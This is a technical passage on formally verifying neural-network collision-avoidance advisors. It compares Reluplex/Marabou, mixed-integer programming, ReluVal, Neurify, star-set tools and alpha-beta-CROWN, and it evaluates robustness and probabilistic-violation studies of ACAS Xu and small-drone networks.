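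Splitting inputs is complete in a slightly weaker sense. Suppose weak left scores exactly 2. The two scores then tie along the edge x₁ = 1, and a tie counts as a violation. Boxes touching this edge never get a bound above zero, however small they become. Their midpoints, such as 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 along x₁, approach the edge without reaching it. A verifier that only halves boxes and tests midpoints would therefore never finish, whereas ReLU splitting leads to a linear program that finds the tie. Exact ties should be rare in trained networks, and time limits leave queries undecided much more often.

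Both terms describe the algorithm in exact arithmetic. Rounding in the verifier or on the aircraft is a separate problem.

### Simplex with lazy splitting: Reluplex and Marabou

Reluplex extends the simplex method, which solves linear programs. Simplex keeps a set of equations and a current value for every variable. If a variable is outside its bounds, simplex rearranges the equations (a pivot) so it can adjust another variable to compensate. If no other variable can compensate within its own bounds, the constraints have no solution.

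Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, b for its input and f for its output, and lets them disagree for a while. It then works as follows:

1. Bring every variable within its bounds, using pivots.
2. Find a ReLU for which f is not max(0, b), and change one of the two to match the other.
3. Return to step 1, because the repair may have pushed another variable out of bounds.
4. If the same ReLU keeps breaking, split the query into one branch with b ≥ 0 and one with b ≤ 0. The original implementation did this after five repairs.
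5. Report SAT if all the constraints hold at once, or UNSAT if every branch has failed.

On the small network with a weak-left score of 1.9, the query requires f₁ + f₂ ≥ 1.9. One possible run starts with all variables at zero and raises f₁ to 1.9. The matching input b₁ must then also be 1.9, so the run sets x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.9. This makes b₂ equal to 0.1, so f₂ becomes 0.1. All the constraints now hold, so the search has found the counterexample (1, 0.9) without a split.

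With 2.6, each repair breaks the other ReLU, because no input gives COC a score above 2. Since f₁ cannot exceed 2, the search might try f₁ = 2 and f₂ = 0.6. The first value requires the input (1, 1), where b₂ is 0 instead of 0.6. Moving to (1, 0.4) corrects b₂ but lowers b₁ to 1.4. Once the algorithm reaches the limit on repairs, it splits and ends up with the three cases from the hand calculation, all of which fail.

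Splitting late saves work because many ReLUs never need to be split. The algorithm tightens the bounds of its variables as it runs, and a ReLU whose input has a positive lower bound must be active. *Reluplex* reports that in the ACAS Xu tests, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often fixed the state of all the others. When a contradiction appears, the algorithm identifies which split caused it and can undo several later splits at once.

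The method is sound because pivots never change the set of solutions and each split covers both states of a ReLU. It is complete because, in the worst case, it can split on every ReLU and solve an ordinary linear program in each branch.

Irfan's team ran their robustness tests in 2020 on Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, which has changed a good deal since then. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a new default procedure, DeepSoI, which replaces the one-at-a-time repairs. It adds up the amounts by which all the ReLUs are violated and searches for values that bring this total to zero. On the small network with 2.6, the total can never fall below 0.6, the gap between the score the query requires and the highest score the network can produce. When the search stalls, Marabou splits on the ReLU that it estimates has the most effect on the total. It also recomputes linear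 bounds at every step of the search, so it now uses many of the same methods as the bound-based tools described below.

Marabou can also produce a certificate for an UNSAT answer. The certificate contains the tree of splits and, for each leaf, a set of multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a linear program has no solution. In the leaf where both ReLUs are active, adding f₁ = x₁ + x₂ to f₂ = x₁ − x₂ gives f₁ + f₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2, but the query requires at least 2.6. A short, separate program can check the sums without relying on the solver. In the version Wu and colleagues describe, certificates work with only some of Marabou's features and not with parallel solving.

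### Mixed-integer programming

Engineers can also hand the whole query to a general-purpose optimiser such as Gurobi. The encoding gives each unstable ReLU an extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the second and fourth conditions force h = z, so the ReLU is active. If a = 0, the first and third force h = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. A linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers is called a mixed-integer program.

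The optimiser first lets a take fractional values between 0 and 1, which gives exactly the triangle relaxation. In the small network, the relaxed solution at (1, 0) has a = 0.75 for both neurons. The optimiser then splits on the fractional variables, trying 0 and 1 in turn. If it is set to minimise the margin, it returns the exact worst-case margin, 0.6, rather than only a yes or no.

The tightness of the relaxation depends heavily on the bounds l and u. The encoding in the appendix of *Reluplex* replaces u and −l with a single very large constant M. If M were 1,000, the first relaxation of the small network would allow a COC score of 1,001 and give a margin bound of −998.4 instead of −0.4. The team tried this encoding with Gurobi on eight simple ACAS Xu queries. Gurobi solved three quickly and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, it succeeded only when it did not have to split.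 The loose constant probably contributed to the timeouts, so the test is weak evidence against mixed-integer programming with good bounds.

Newer tools calculate tight bounds first and then use them to build the optimisation program. Marabou has an optional mode that does this. Wu and colleagues justify the mode by noting that Gurobi and their own solver can do well on different queries. The method is sound and complete for ReLU networks, up to the optimiser's numerical tolerances.

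### Symbolic intervals: ReluVal and Neurify

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduced ReluVal, which needs no solver. It improves on interval arithmetic by carrying formulas through the network instead of numbers. In the part of the small example where x₁ is between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ is between −0.5 and 0.5, both ReLUs are active. Interval arithmetic finds that each neuron is at most 1.5 and the margin is at least −0.4. ReluVal keeps the formulas x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ and adds them to get 2x₁ before inserting the range of x₁, which shows that the margin is at least 0.6.

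At an unstable ReLU, however, ReluVal may have to drop the formula and continue with the plain range from 0 to u. On the full square both ReLUs are unstable, so its first bound is −1.4, no better than interval arithmetic. It then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the bounds for the current box, and close the box if they prove the property.
2. Otherwise run the network at the midpoint, and report a counterexample if the property fails there.
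3. Otherwise cut the box in half along the most influential input, and repeat for both halves.

ReluVal measures an input's influence by multiplying the width of its range by a bound on how steeply the output changes with that input. Five boxes are enough for the small network: the left half of the square, and the right half cut into four strips along x₂. The triangle relaxation needed only three because its bounds are tighter. When the weak-left score is 1.9, repeatedly halving the x₁ range and keeping the right half gives midpoints at 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.9375 and 0.96875. The last midpoint has a COC score of 1.9375 and is a counterexample.

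If the bounds on steepness show that a score never falls as an input increases, the score is highest at the upper end of that input's range, and ReluVal needs to check only the ends. In the small network, the slope of the COC score along x₁ is between 0 and 2. The score therefore reaches its maximum on the edge x₁ = 1, where both ReLUs are active and the score is exactly 2. This proves the property without any cuts.

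ReluVal is sound, and its bounds provably converge. Cutting each input's range into N equal parts reduces the overestimate to at most 2L·w/N, where w is the width of the original box and L limits how fast the computed output range can grow with the input range. But halving the error with uniform cuts means halving the ranges of all five inputs, which multiplies the number of boxes by 32. The tool therefore depends on choosing its cuts well, and it reports a timeout if it reaches a preset number of rounds.

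Neurify came from the same group at Columbia University in the same year. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, changed both the bounds and the splitting. Neurify keeps a formula even at an unstable ReLU by enclosing the function between two parallel lines:

u/(u − l) · z ≤ h ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

For the small network this means z/2 ≤ h ≤ z/2 + 1. The upper line is the top of the triangle, so Neurify starts at −0.4 where ReluVal starts at −1.4. The upper line is at most 1 too high, while ReluVal's plain range can be 2 too high. The lower line is looser than the triangle, since it allows h = −1 at z = −2, but this way Neurify carries only one lower and one upper formula per neuron through later layers.

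Neurify also splits ReLUs instead of inputs. It passes the relaxed constraints to a linear-programming solver, which either shows that they can't be satisfied or returns a possible counterexample. Neurify then runs the network on that input to check it. If the counterexample is false, as (1, 0) is when weak left scores 2.6, Neurify splits the unstable ReLU that most influences the output and tries again. Once it has split every unstable ReLU, no approximation is left, so the method is sound and complete.

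ReluVal and Neurify are easy to confuse. In the main study of the small-drone networks, Irfan and colleagues name ReluVal as the verifier in their analysis of whole encounters, but they cite the Neurify paper. They probably did use ReluVal, since they name it throughout and chose it for its speed on small input regions, where splitting the inputs works well. Both tools are sound, so the mix-up does not affect the safety result, but it matters to anyone trying to reproduce the work.

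### Star sets: NNV and nnenum

NNV, from Vanderbilt University, and nnenum, from Stony Brook University, compute the set of all values that each layer can produce. They describe this set as a star, which has a centre c, some direction vectors v₁, …, v_k, and linear constraints on how far a point may lie along each direction:

{ c + t₁v₁ + … + t_k v_k : the coefficients t satisfy the constraints }

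The tool applies a linear layer exactly by multiplying the star's centre and directions by the weight matrix and adding the biases to the centre. The constraints stay the same. At an unstable ReLU, the tool splits the star into two copies. It adds the constraint z ≥ 0 to the first and z ≤ 0 to the second, and sets that neuron's value to zero in the second.

In the small network, the first star is the input square. The linear layer turns it into a diamond of possible inputs to the two ReLUs, with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Interval arithmetic would enclose this diamond in a square twice its area, which includes the impossible point (2, 2). Cutting the diamond at both ReLUs gives four pieces. The ReLUs then set negative values to zero, which turns the pieces into a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), two of its sides, and one of its corners. The COC score therefore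 ranges exactly from 0 to 2, and the margin from 0.6 to 2.6.

This exact analysis is sound and complete, but the number of stars can double at every unstable ReLU. A faster version keeps a single star and adds a coefficient for each unstable ReLU, limited by the triangle constraints. It is sound but incomplete, and it gives −0.4 for the small network. Both tools move from rough to exact analysis as needed. According to the description published by Ladner and colleagues, NNV first runs sample inputs to look for a counterexample, then tries increasingly precise approximations, and finally uses exact analysis where it can.

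When a property fails, star sets have the advantage of yielding every counterexample in the box. Their coefficients still refer to the original inputs, so the verifier only has to add the forbidden output as another constraint. For the small network with a weak-left score of 1.9, the counterexamples form a thin strip along x₁ = 1 that covers about 2.6% of the square. This shows an engineer how large the faulty region is, which a single counterexample does not.

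### Optimised linear bounds: α,β-CROWN

The tool α,β-CROWN works backwards through the network from the margin. At each layer it replaces every unstable ReLU with a straight line above or below it, until the bound on the margin is a linear function of the inputs. The minimum of this function over a box is easy to find, because it occurs where each input is at the end of its range that gives the lower value. The calculation is mostly matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor can handle many boxes at once.

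The α refers to the slope of the lower lines. The tool can choose any α between 0 and 1, because the line h ≥ αz then lies on or below the ReLU. In the small network, the margin depends only on upper lines, so the bound stays at −0.4 for every α. The choice would matter for an advisory with the score h₁ − h₂, because an upper bound on that score needs a lower line for h₂. With α = 1 the bound is 3, and with α = 0.5 it is 2, the true maximum. The tool adjusts the slopes of all the neurons by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights. Stopping the search early makes the bound looser but not unsound, because every slope in the permitted range gives a valid bound.

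The β accounts for the conditions that splitting adds. In the branch where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, a bound computed from the box alone still allows x₁ + x₂ to reach 2. The tool can subtract β(x₁ + x₂) from the expression it is bounding, for any β ≥ 0. The subtracted term is never positive in this branch, so the result is still a valid upper bound. With β = 1, the bound on x₁ + x₂ falls from 2 to 0, which is exact. The tool tunes β as it does α, so it doesn't need to call a linear-programming solver for every branch.

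These bounds alone are sound but incomplete. Branch and bound makes the method complete for ReLU networks, because enough splits leave only linear pieces. The tool, which won the 2026 competition, also adds cutting planes, which are constraints that rule out impossible combinations of ReLU states. For smaller networks, according to Ladner and colleagues, it can pass its tightened bounds to a mixed-integer optimiser.

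### Choosing a method for five inputs

The collision-avoidance networks have unusually few inputs. Cutting each input range in two gives 32 boxes for a network with five inputs, but 2⁷⁸⁴ for an image network with 784. Several tools take this into account. PyRAT, a French verifier that took part in the same competition, splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks. Marabou's parallel mode splits inputs by default when there are ten or fewer.

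The evidence for splitting inputs is less clear than this practice suggests. Neurify, which splits ReLUs, was faster than ReluVal, which splits inputs, on 14 of 15 ACAS Xu properties. But Neurify also has tighter bounds, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped. The experiment that separated the two changes used image networks, where splitting inputs works worst. For a network with five inputs, tight linear bounds combined with input splitting are a reasonable first choice.

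| Tool | What it splits | Complete? | Good choice for a five-input network when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | ReLUs or inputs | yes | the region is not a plain box, or someone else must be able to check the proof |
| Mixed-integer optimiser | ReLUs | yes | the exact worst margin matters, or another tool's answer needs a second opinion |
| ReluVal | inputs | yes, apart from exact ties | there are very many small boxes |
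| Neurify | ReLUs | yes | the boxes are wide and leave many ReLUs unstable |
| NNV, nnenum | ReLUs | in exact mode | the full set of outputs or counterexamples is needed |
| α,β-CROWN | ReLUs or inputs | yes | there are thousands of queries and a graphics processor to run them on |

The shape of the input region can determine which verifier is suitable. Irfan's team defined its boxes by distance and bearing, but the networks take x and y, so the boxes became regions with slanted sides. Marabou accepts any linear constraint on the inputs, but a tool that takes only upper and lower bounds would need a larger box around each region, and a counterexample could then lie outside the region of interest. An engineer starting today would also have an easier time with a tool whose developers still support it, and neither ReluVal nor Neurify entered the 2026 competition.

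### Proved, violated or undecided

An **UNSAT** result proves the property for one network, one region and one forbidden output, so a robustness claim still needs the other three queries. The query may also contain a mistake. If someone swaps a lower and an upper bound, the region is empty and the verifier correctly returns UNSAT. Rerunning the query without the output condition exposes this error, because the answer should then be SAT, but a query with an empty region will still return UNSAT. For important results, an engineer can check a certificate or repeat the query with a tool that uses a different algorithm.

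The meaning of UNSAT depends on the tool, and it is not always a proof in the sense used here. SobolBox, another entrant in 2026, searches sampled inputs for the extremes of the output and reports UNSAT if these satisfy the property. Its own description calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". NNV has an optional mode with only probabilistic guarantees.

After a proof succeeds for one box, *Reluplex* suggests a binary search to find how much larger the box could be. The search doubles or halves the radius until one value is proved and a larger one fails, then narrows the gap between them.

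**SAT** means the verifier has found a counterexample. The first step is to run the network on it, preferably with the software that will fly on the drone. The competition's organisers run a similar check with a fixed reference program. Since 2026 they have required the input to lie strictly within the specified region, and they put outputs that miss the forbidden range by up to 10⁻⁴ in a separate category, because rounding could explain the miss.

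A confirmed counterexample disproves the property for the box as a whole, but the property may still hold in most of the box. The engineer can split the box and repeat the query on each part. ReluVal has a setting that keeps splitting after a violation to separate the safe parts from the rest. Someone who knows the system must then judge whether the unsafe part contains a real error or just a decision boundary.

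**If the verifier returns "unknown" or times out, the query is undecided.** This result is not evidence of safety or danger. The bound may still show how close the verifier came to a proof. In the small network, the right half of the square had a bound of −0.07 after one cut, and one more cut was enough to decide it. A bound of −50 would suggest that the box is far too large or the relaxation far too loose.

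The simplest remedy for a query that times out is more time, followed by smaller boxes, tighter bounds and a different algorithm. Marabou's search is partly random, so it can also run the same query several times with different random seeds. Irfan and colleagues sampled 36,375 boxes, of which 98 needed more processor threads than the standard setting allowed, and most of those also needed more time. All of them eventually finished.

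If a query remains undecided, the analysis must assume the worse answer. A robustness study counts the box as not proved robust, and an analysis of whole encounters assumes that the network might give the advisory in question. These assumptions may make the network look worse than it is, but they keep the final claim sound.

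## Covering a whole network: the robustness test of the small-drone prototype

Each query covers one box, so judging a whole network requires boxes that cover much of its input space and a way to combine the answers. Irfan and colleagues had more than 810,000 training points per network, so checking a small neighbourhood around every grid point would have been slow. It would also have failed near decision boundaries. They therefore merged neighbouring points with the same advisory into larger boxes and queried those.

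### From grid points to boxes

The method first sorts a network's grid points into clusters. A cluster is a set of adjacent points that have the same advisory in the table. Clusters can have any shape, but verifiers usually need a convex region with flat sides, so a greedy algorithm cuts each cluster into boxes. It takes the points one at a time and does the following:

1. Find the smallest box that contains both the new point and an existing box.
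2. If every grid point in this larger box belongs to the cluster, keep it.
3. Otherwise try the next existing box, and start a new box at the point if none can grow.

Suppose the table advises weak left at 2,000 and 3,000 ft for bearings of 9, 18 and 27 degrees, but at 4,000 ft only for 9 degrees. The six points at 2,000 and 3,000 ft form one box. Extending that box to the seventh point would also include the points at 4,000 ft and 18 or 27 degrees, which have a different advisory. The seventh point therefore gets its own box, and no box covers the strip between 3,000 and 4,000 ft.

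These gaps keep decision boundaries out of the boxes, since a boundary in the table always lies between grid points with different advisories. They also exclude some harmless regions. At 9 degrees, for example, the advisory is weak left at both 3,000 and 4,000 ft, but the stretch between them goes unchecked. Irfan and colleagues left to future work a second pass that would include such regions.

The paper's text is a better guide for reimplementing the algorithm than its printed pseudocode. The pseudocode removes each point from the cluster before testing whether the larger box lies inside the cluster, so no box would ever grow.

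The average network had 5,067 clusters and 75,801 boxes, and the number of boxes ranged from 2,445 to 87,631. Clustering took up to 12 hours per network and cut the number of regions to check by about a factor of ten.

These numbers imply that many boxes are flat, meaning that they have a single value for some input, such as one exact ownship speed. A proof for a flat box holds only at that value. A box with some width in all five inputs needs at least two grid values of each, which makes 2⁵ = 32 points. With 810,000 points per network, the average box has only 11, so at least two boxes in three must be flat. The full grid has 2.42 million states per network, but even that gives an average just under 32, and the largest boxes have far more points than average, so many others must have fewer than 32. The paper does not explain how the team measured the volume of flat boxes, though the obvious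 way is to ignore the inputs that have no width.

### The robust volume ratio

A box that fails may still be robust in most of its volume, so Irfan and colleagues split each failing box into four by halving its two widest inputs, and checked each part again. They stopped when every side was down to 5% of its input's full range. If A is the set of boxes that still fail at this size, the robust volume ratio of the original box H is

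r(H) = (vol(H) − Σ vol(h)) / vol(H), summed over the boxes h in A

For example, suppose H fails and three of its quarters pass. The fourth quarter fails, so the algorithm splits it into four sixteenths, of which two pass and two fail. If the sixteenths have reached the minimum size, A contains the two that failed, each with 1/16 of H's volume, and r(H) = 1 − 2/16 = 87.5%. The calculation needs nine robustness checks, each with up to four queries.

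The ratio is a lower bound because the algorithm counts a smallest box as failing in full even if only one corner is wrong. If it split the two failing sixteenths once more and only one quarter of each failed, the ratio would rise to 96.9% for the same network. A ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the stopping size. Here the stopping size is 5% of each input's range, which is about 1,800 ft of distance, 18 degrees of bearing and of heading, 19 ft/s of ownship speed and 60 ft/s of intruder speed. The 1,800 ft is three times the width of the position error in the earlier ADS-B example.

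*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) gives a general form of this measure. A network satisfies a quantitative property if at least a proportion p of the input volume produces an acceptable output. Adding up only the regions that a verifier has proved gives a sound lower bound on that proportion. *PREMAP* (2024) replaces boxes with polytopes, flat-sided regions that can follow a slanted boundary more closely. It took 429 seconds to prove a 90% share for a network that controls a simulated lunar lander. Irfan and colleagues also suggest polytopes as an improvement to their clustering.

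### From distance and bearing to x and y

The boxes use the table's distance ρ and bearing θ, but the networks take x and y. In x and y, a box becomes a piece of a ring, with two straight sides and two curved ones. The straight sides are easy to express as linear constraints. Irfan and colleagues replaced the outer arc with the straight line between its endpoints, and the inner arc with the tangent at its midpoint.

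Both lines cut slivers off the region and add nothing to it, so every counterexample in the smaller region also lies in the original box and is genuine. However, a proof for the smaller region does not cover the slivers. With an outer approximation, a proof would cover the whole box, but some counterexamples might lie outside it.

For a box from 5,000 to 6,000 ft that is 18 degrees wide, the slivers make up about 7% of the area. They grow quickly with the range of bearings, and eventually nothing remains between the two lines. The region is non-empty only if

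ρ_min ≤ ρ_max · cos((θ_max − θ_min)/2)

With the same distances, a box wider than 67 degrees leaves an empty region. So does any box with a single distance and more than one bearing. The verifier would return UNSAT for an empty region, and the algorithm would count the box as fully robust without examining the network. Irfan and colleagues do not mention this case. They may have handled it separately, but anyone who reuses the formulas should check for empty regions first.

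### Results for 45 networks

The 45 networks had about 3.4 million boxes between them. The team drew 36,375 at random, roughly 1%, and computed their ratios with Marabou.

| Boxes | Marabou threads | Solving time |
|---|---|---|
| 36,277 | 4 | within 20 minutes (median 3 seconds, mean 14 seconds) |
| 95 | 8 | within 2 hours |
| 3 | 96 | within 45 minutes |

The median network was robust in 99.66% of the volume tested, and the mean was 97.68%. Of the 45 networks, 41 were above 95%, three were between 80% and 95%, and one was at 67.03%. The paper doesn't give that network's previous advisory or its value of τ. Marabou found counterexamples in every network, so none was fully robust even on its own sample.

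Irfan and colleagues plot one of the largest boxes, a COC region from the network for τ = 40 s and a previous advisory of strong left. The network advises COC in most of the box but not in a few small pockets. The splitting locates these pockets, so an engineer can examine them.

These results are good evidence that the networks usually agree with the table between grid points as well as on them, but much weaker evidence of safety. Apart from the slivers, each ratio is based on proofs, but the figure for a whole network is a statistical estimate from 1% of its boxes, and the team gives no margin of error. If a fault affected only 100 of a network's boxes, a 1% sample would miss all of them 37% of the time. A proportional sample would have included only about 25 boxes from the network with 2,445.

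The team chose to sample because it meant the experiment as a proof of concept. If a whole box takes 14 seconds on average, a single four-thread job would need about a year and a half for all 3.4 million. A hundred such jobs in parallel would need less than a week, plus extra time for the hardest boxes.

Checking every box would still leave the gaps between boxes unchecked, and in five dimensions those gaps can make up much of the input space. On an evenly spaced grid, a box with four values of each input spans three steps along each input, and the gap to the next box spans one. Boxes of this size would cover (3/4)⁵, or about 24%, of the input space. The paper does not report what share its boxes cover.

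Volume is also a poor measure of danger. Distances below 2,000 ft make up about 4% of the distance range. If the boxes covered that range evenly, a network could fail at all of those distances and still score almost 96%. For comparison, 41 of the 45 networks scored above 95%.

The ratio also depends on how the boxes are combined. In slides on the study, Irfan and colleagues define it as the total robust volume divided by the total volume. Suppose a COC box with a volume of 99 is fully robust and a turn box with a volume of 1 is 20% robust. Pooling the volumes gives 99.2%, while averaging the two ratios gives 60%. If the team pooled volumes across each network, the large COC boxes dominate the results. Separate figures for each advisory would show how robust the turn boxes are. This would be especially useful because the public ACAS Xu networks match their tables much less often in turn states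 than in COC states.

A pocket where the network fails does not always lead to a collision either, because later advisories can correct a bad one. Despite these failures, the same team's analysis of complete encounters found no near mid-air collisions under idealised flight.

### Choosing regions from the data

*DeepSafe*, an earlier method by Gopinath and colleagues, also groups points by advisory, but it looks for regions where the network is likely to be right. It runs k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, with k equal to the number of advisories. If a cluster contains several advisories, it runs k-means again inside that cluster until every cluster has only one. It then shrinks each cluster's radius to the average distance of its points from the centre, which keeps the region away from edges with few points.

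For one ACAS Xu network, 2,662,704 labelled inputs gave 7,100 clusters with more than one point. The team checked the 40 densest, with a limit of 12 hours each:

- 18 were safe against every wrong advisory.
- 9 were safe against some wrong advisories, and the solver ran out of time on the others.
- 3 produced no result in time.
- 6 contained counterexamples.

These add up to 36, and the paper does not account for the other four. The system's developers suggested that a credible counterexample in the six failures should have the same heading and both speeds as nearby inputs that the network classifies correctly. When the team fixed these three inputs and varied only distance and bearing, two of the six clusters had no counterexamples left.

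*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) reports a later total of 177 proved regions, of which 125 were safe against every wrong advisory and 52 against particular ones. In one region, the network advises COC for all inputs within an L1 distance of 0.28 from a given centre. If the inputs are scaled by their ranges, any one input can move by 28% of its range while the others stay fixed, but the region fills less than 0.05% of the five-dimensional input space.

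Proofs like these are useful when an engineer needs stated conditions under which the network's advisory is certain. They don't show how good the network is overall, because the method picks the densest clusters, where the network should do best. A random sample of boxes shows that better, even though the boxes have gaps.

### Bounding the probability of a violation

Other researchers skip the clustering and ask how likely the network is to break a rule when its inputs follow a given probability distribution. If every input in a box is equally likely, this probability is the share of the box's volume where the network breaks the rule. Computing it exactly is #P-hard, which means no efficient algorithm is expected to exist, so most methods compute bounds instead.

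Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, use sampling. Their algorithm, ε-ProVe, runs the network on 3,500 random inputs in a box. If all of them satisfy the rule, the algorithm accepts the box as safe. If all violate it, the algorithm marks the box as unsafe, and if the results are mixed, it splits the box. (The ε in the name is the smallest box side, not an input error.)

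If less than a fraction R of a box were safe, the probability that n random inputs would all be safe would be below Rⁿ. For R = 0.995 and n = 3,500, that is about 2 in 100 million. Even with 10,000 boxes, this gives 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of every accepted box is safe. The remaining 0.5% could still contain violations, so acceptance does not prove that the whole box is safe.

ε-ProVe is fast and shows where the safe regions are. The test case was rule φ2 on the public ACAS Xu networks, which forbids COC from being the worst advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. On one network, ε-ProVe took 27 seconds to find 2,462 regions that cover 97.47% of the rule's box. A million random inputs put the safe share at 99.25% in under a second, but they gave no map of the safe regions.

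Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, compute bounds on the violation rate that hold with certainty. Their algorithm uses branch and bound to split the input space into parts. It adds up the probability of the parts where it proves that the rule always holds, and separately the probability of the parts where it proves that the rule always fails. The true violation rate is at least the second total and at most one minus the first. Irfan's method never proves that the rule fails throughout a box, so it gives only the upper bound. The network at 67.03% could therefore be much better than its ratio suggests.

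The results for φ2 show the trade-off between speed and certainty. Each pair of numbers identifies a network by its previous advisory and its value of τ.

| Network | Exact violation rate | Certain bounds after 1 hour | ε-ProVe's upper limit, 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) | 1.12 to 1.75% | 3.61% (65 s) |
| 4,9 | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) | 0.08 to 0.29% | 0.73% (20 s) |
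| 5,8 | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) | 1.97 to 2.57% | 4.52% (57 s) |

Upper bounds that hold with certainty don't always take longer to compute. After ten seconds, Boetius and colleagues had such bounds of 2.92% for network 4,3 and 4.13% for network 5,8, both lower than the limits ε-ProVe gave after about a minute.

Small sensor errors are usually more common than large ones, so *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses Gaussian rather than uniform inputs. Its algorithm samples the network to estimate where the rule starts to fail. It then fits a regression tree, which divides the inputs into boxes through a series of yes-or-no cuts on single inputs, so that the boxes follow that boundary. A verifier classifies each box as safe, unsafe or undecided, and the algorithm continues with the most probable undecided box.

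They tested φ2 on nine ACAS Xu networks. The probability of satisfying the rule was between 98.5 and 100% for network 1,6 and between 92.3 and 97.2% for network 3,1, so network 3,1 provably breaks the rule for at least 2.8% of the input distribution. Across the nine networks, the intervals were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points wide, and computing each one took between 47 seconds and six and a half minutes with a graphics processor. Li and colleagues describe φ2 as forbidding COC from being the best advisory, but probabilities this high are consistent only with the usual rule, since COC is normally right for a distant, slow intruder. They also report that branch and bound timed out after two hours on all nine networks. This basic version always halves the longest side, and Boetius and colleagues found another way of choosing splits more effective in practice.

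A probability gives more information than a yes-or-no answer. Two networks may both fail a query, one in a tiny corner of the box and the other in a third of it, and only a measure of size distinguishes them. A realistic distribution also gives more weight to common encounters and sensor errors.

The main drawback of a probabilistic guarantee is that it allows failures. A proof for a box holds for every input in it, whatever the distribution, but a network with a violation rate of 0.1% could still give a wrong advisory where it is most dangerous. The rate also depends on the chosen distribution, and a uniform or Gaussian distribution over a box does not model real traffic.

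A rate for single inputs is not directly a rate for encounters. If each second carried an independent 1% chance of a wrong advisory, 26% of 30-second encounters would include at least one. Real errors are not independent. A sensor with a constant bias can keep the inputs in a region where the network gives wrong advisories for many seconds, which is more dangerous than an isolated error that the next advisory corrects.

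The bounds are also too wide for very rare events. The narrowest interval in the table spans 0.21 percentage points, about 20,000 times the 10⁻⁷ probability in the ADS-B containment limit. For failures that must be that rare, engineers still need to prove that the network gives no wrong advisory in the region, or that the aircraft stay apart even when it gives one.

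## Why the checks grow expensive and what brings the cost down

A proof about a whole network needs millions of queries, and one query can take from a fraction of a second to several days. The running time depends mainly on how many ReLUs are unstable in the box and how many inputs the network has.

### Undecided ReLUs and extra inputs

A verifier that splits on n unstable ReLUs may have to check up to 2ⁿ cases. A small-drone network has 150 ReLUs, so the maximum is 2¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵. For an ACAS Xu network with 300, it is 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. No computer could check that many cases for either network.

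But most of these patterns can never occur, because the networks have only five inputs. Each ReLU in the first layer changes state along a flat cut through the input space, and 30 flat cuts divide a five-dimensional space into at most 174,437 pieces, far fewer than 2³⁰. Inside each piece, the next layer's ReLUs also switch along flat cuts, so five layers produce at most 174,437⁵ pieces, or about 10²⁶. That is still too many to enumerate, but about 10¹⁹ times fewer than 2¹⁵⁰.

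When a check splits the input ranges into cells, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Cutting each range into 20 slices gives 20⁵ = 3.2 million cells for five inputs and 20⁷ = 1.28 billion for seven. At a millisecond per cell, checking them all takes about 53 minutes for five inputs and 15 days for seven. The small-drone prototype keeps each network to five inputs by using τ and the previous advisory to select the network. Its 50 networks have 160 million cells in total.

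The two sources of computing time are linked, since a smaller box usually leaves fewer ReLUs unstable. The robustness tests in *Reluplex* show the combined effect. At one test point, a proof took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01, 221 seconds for 0.025, 1,331 seconds for 0.05 and about four hours for 0.1. The tenfold increase in radius made the box's volume 100,000 times as large and the proof about 2,400 times as long. The time also depends on the result, because the solver can stop at the first counterexample but must cover every case to complete a proof. At another point, it found a counterexample at radius 0.05 in 24 seconds but needed 609 seconds for a proof at 0.025.

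Two networks that compute the same function can take different amounts of computation to verify. The ReluSplitter benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues include in the 2026 verification contest, rewrites networks to make more of their ReLUs unstable without changing their outputs. PyRAT decided every ACAS Xu query in that contest but only 94 of the 120 ReluSplitter queries, though the comparison is rough because ReluSplitter also contains image networks.

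### What NP-completeness means here

*Reluplex* proves that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input satisfies given linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. A proposed input is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody therefore expects an algorithm that is fast on every network.

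The proof translates a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. For a clause with the three values q₁, q₂ and q₃, one ReLU computes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

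which is 1 if at least one value is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network adds up the y values, and the output condition requires the sum to equal the number of clauses. An input that meets the condition is a solution of the formula, so a fast verifier would also be a fast 3-SAT solver.

The inputs of a real network are continuous, however, and setting every variable to 0.5 would satisfy every clause. The proof must therefore also force each input close to 0 or 1. The printed version requires max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, but this expression is 0 at x = 0.5, so the requirement does not rule out that value. Requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to be 0 completes the proof, because for x between 0 and 1 this expression is 0 only at the two ends.

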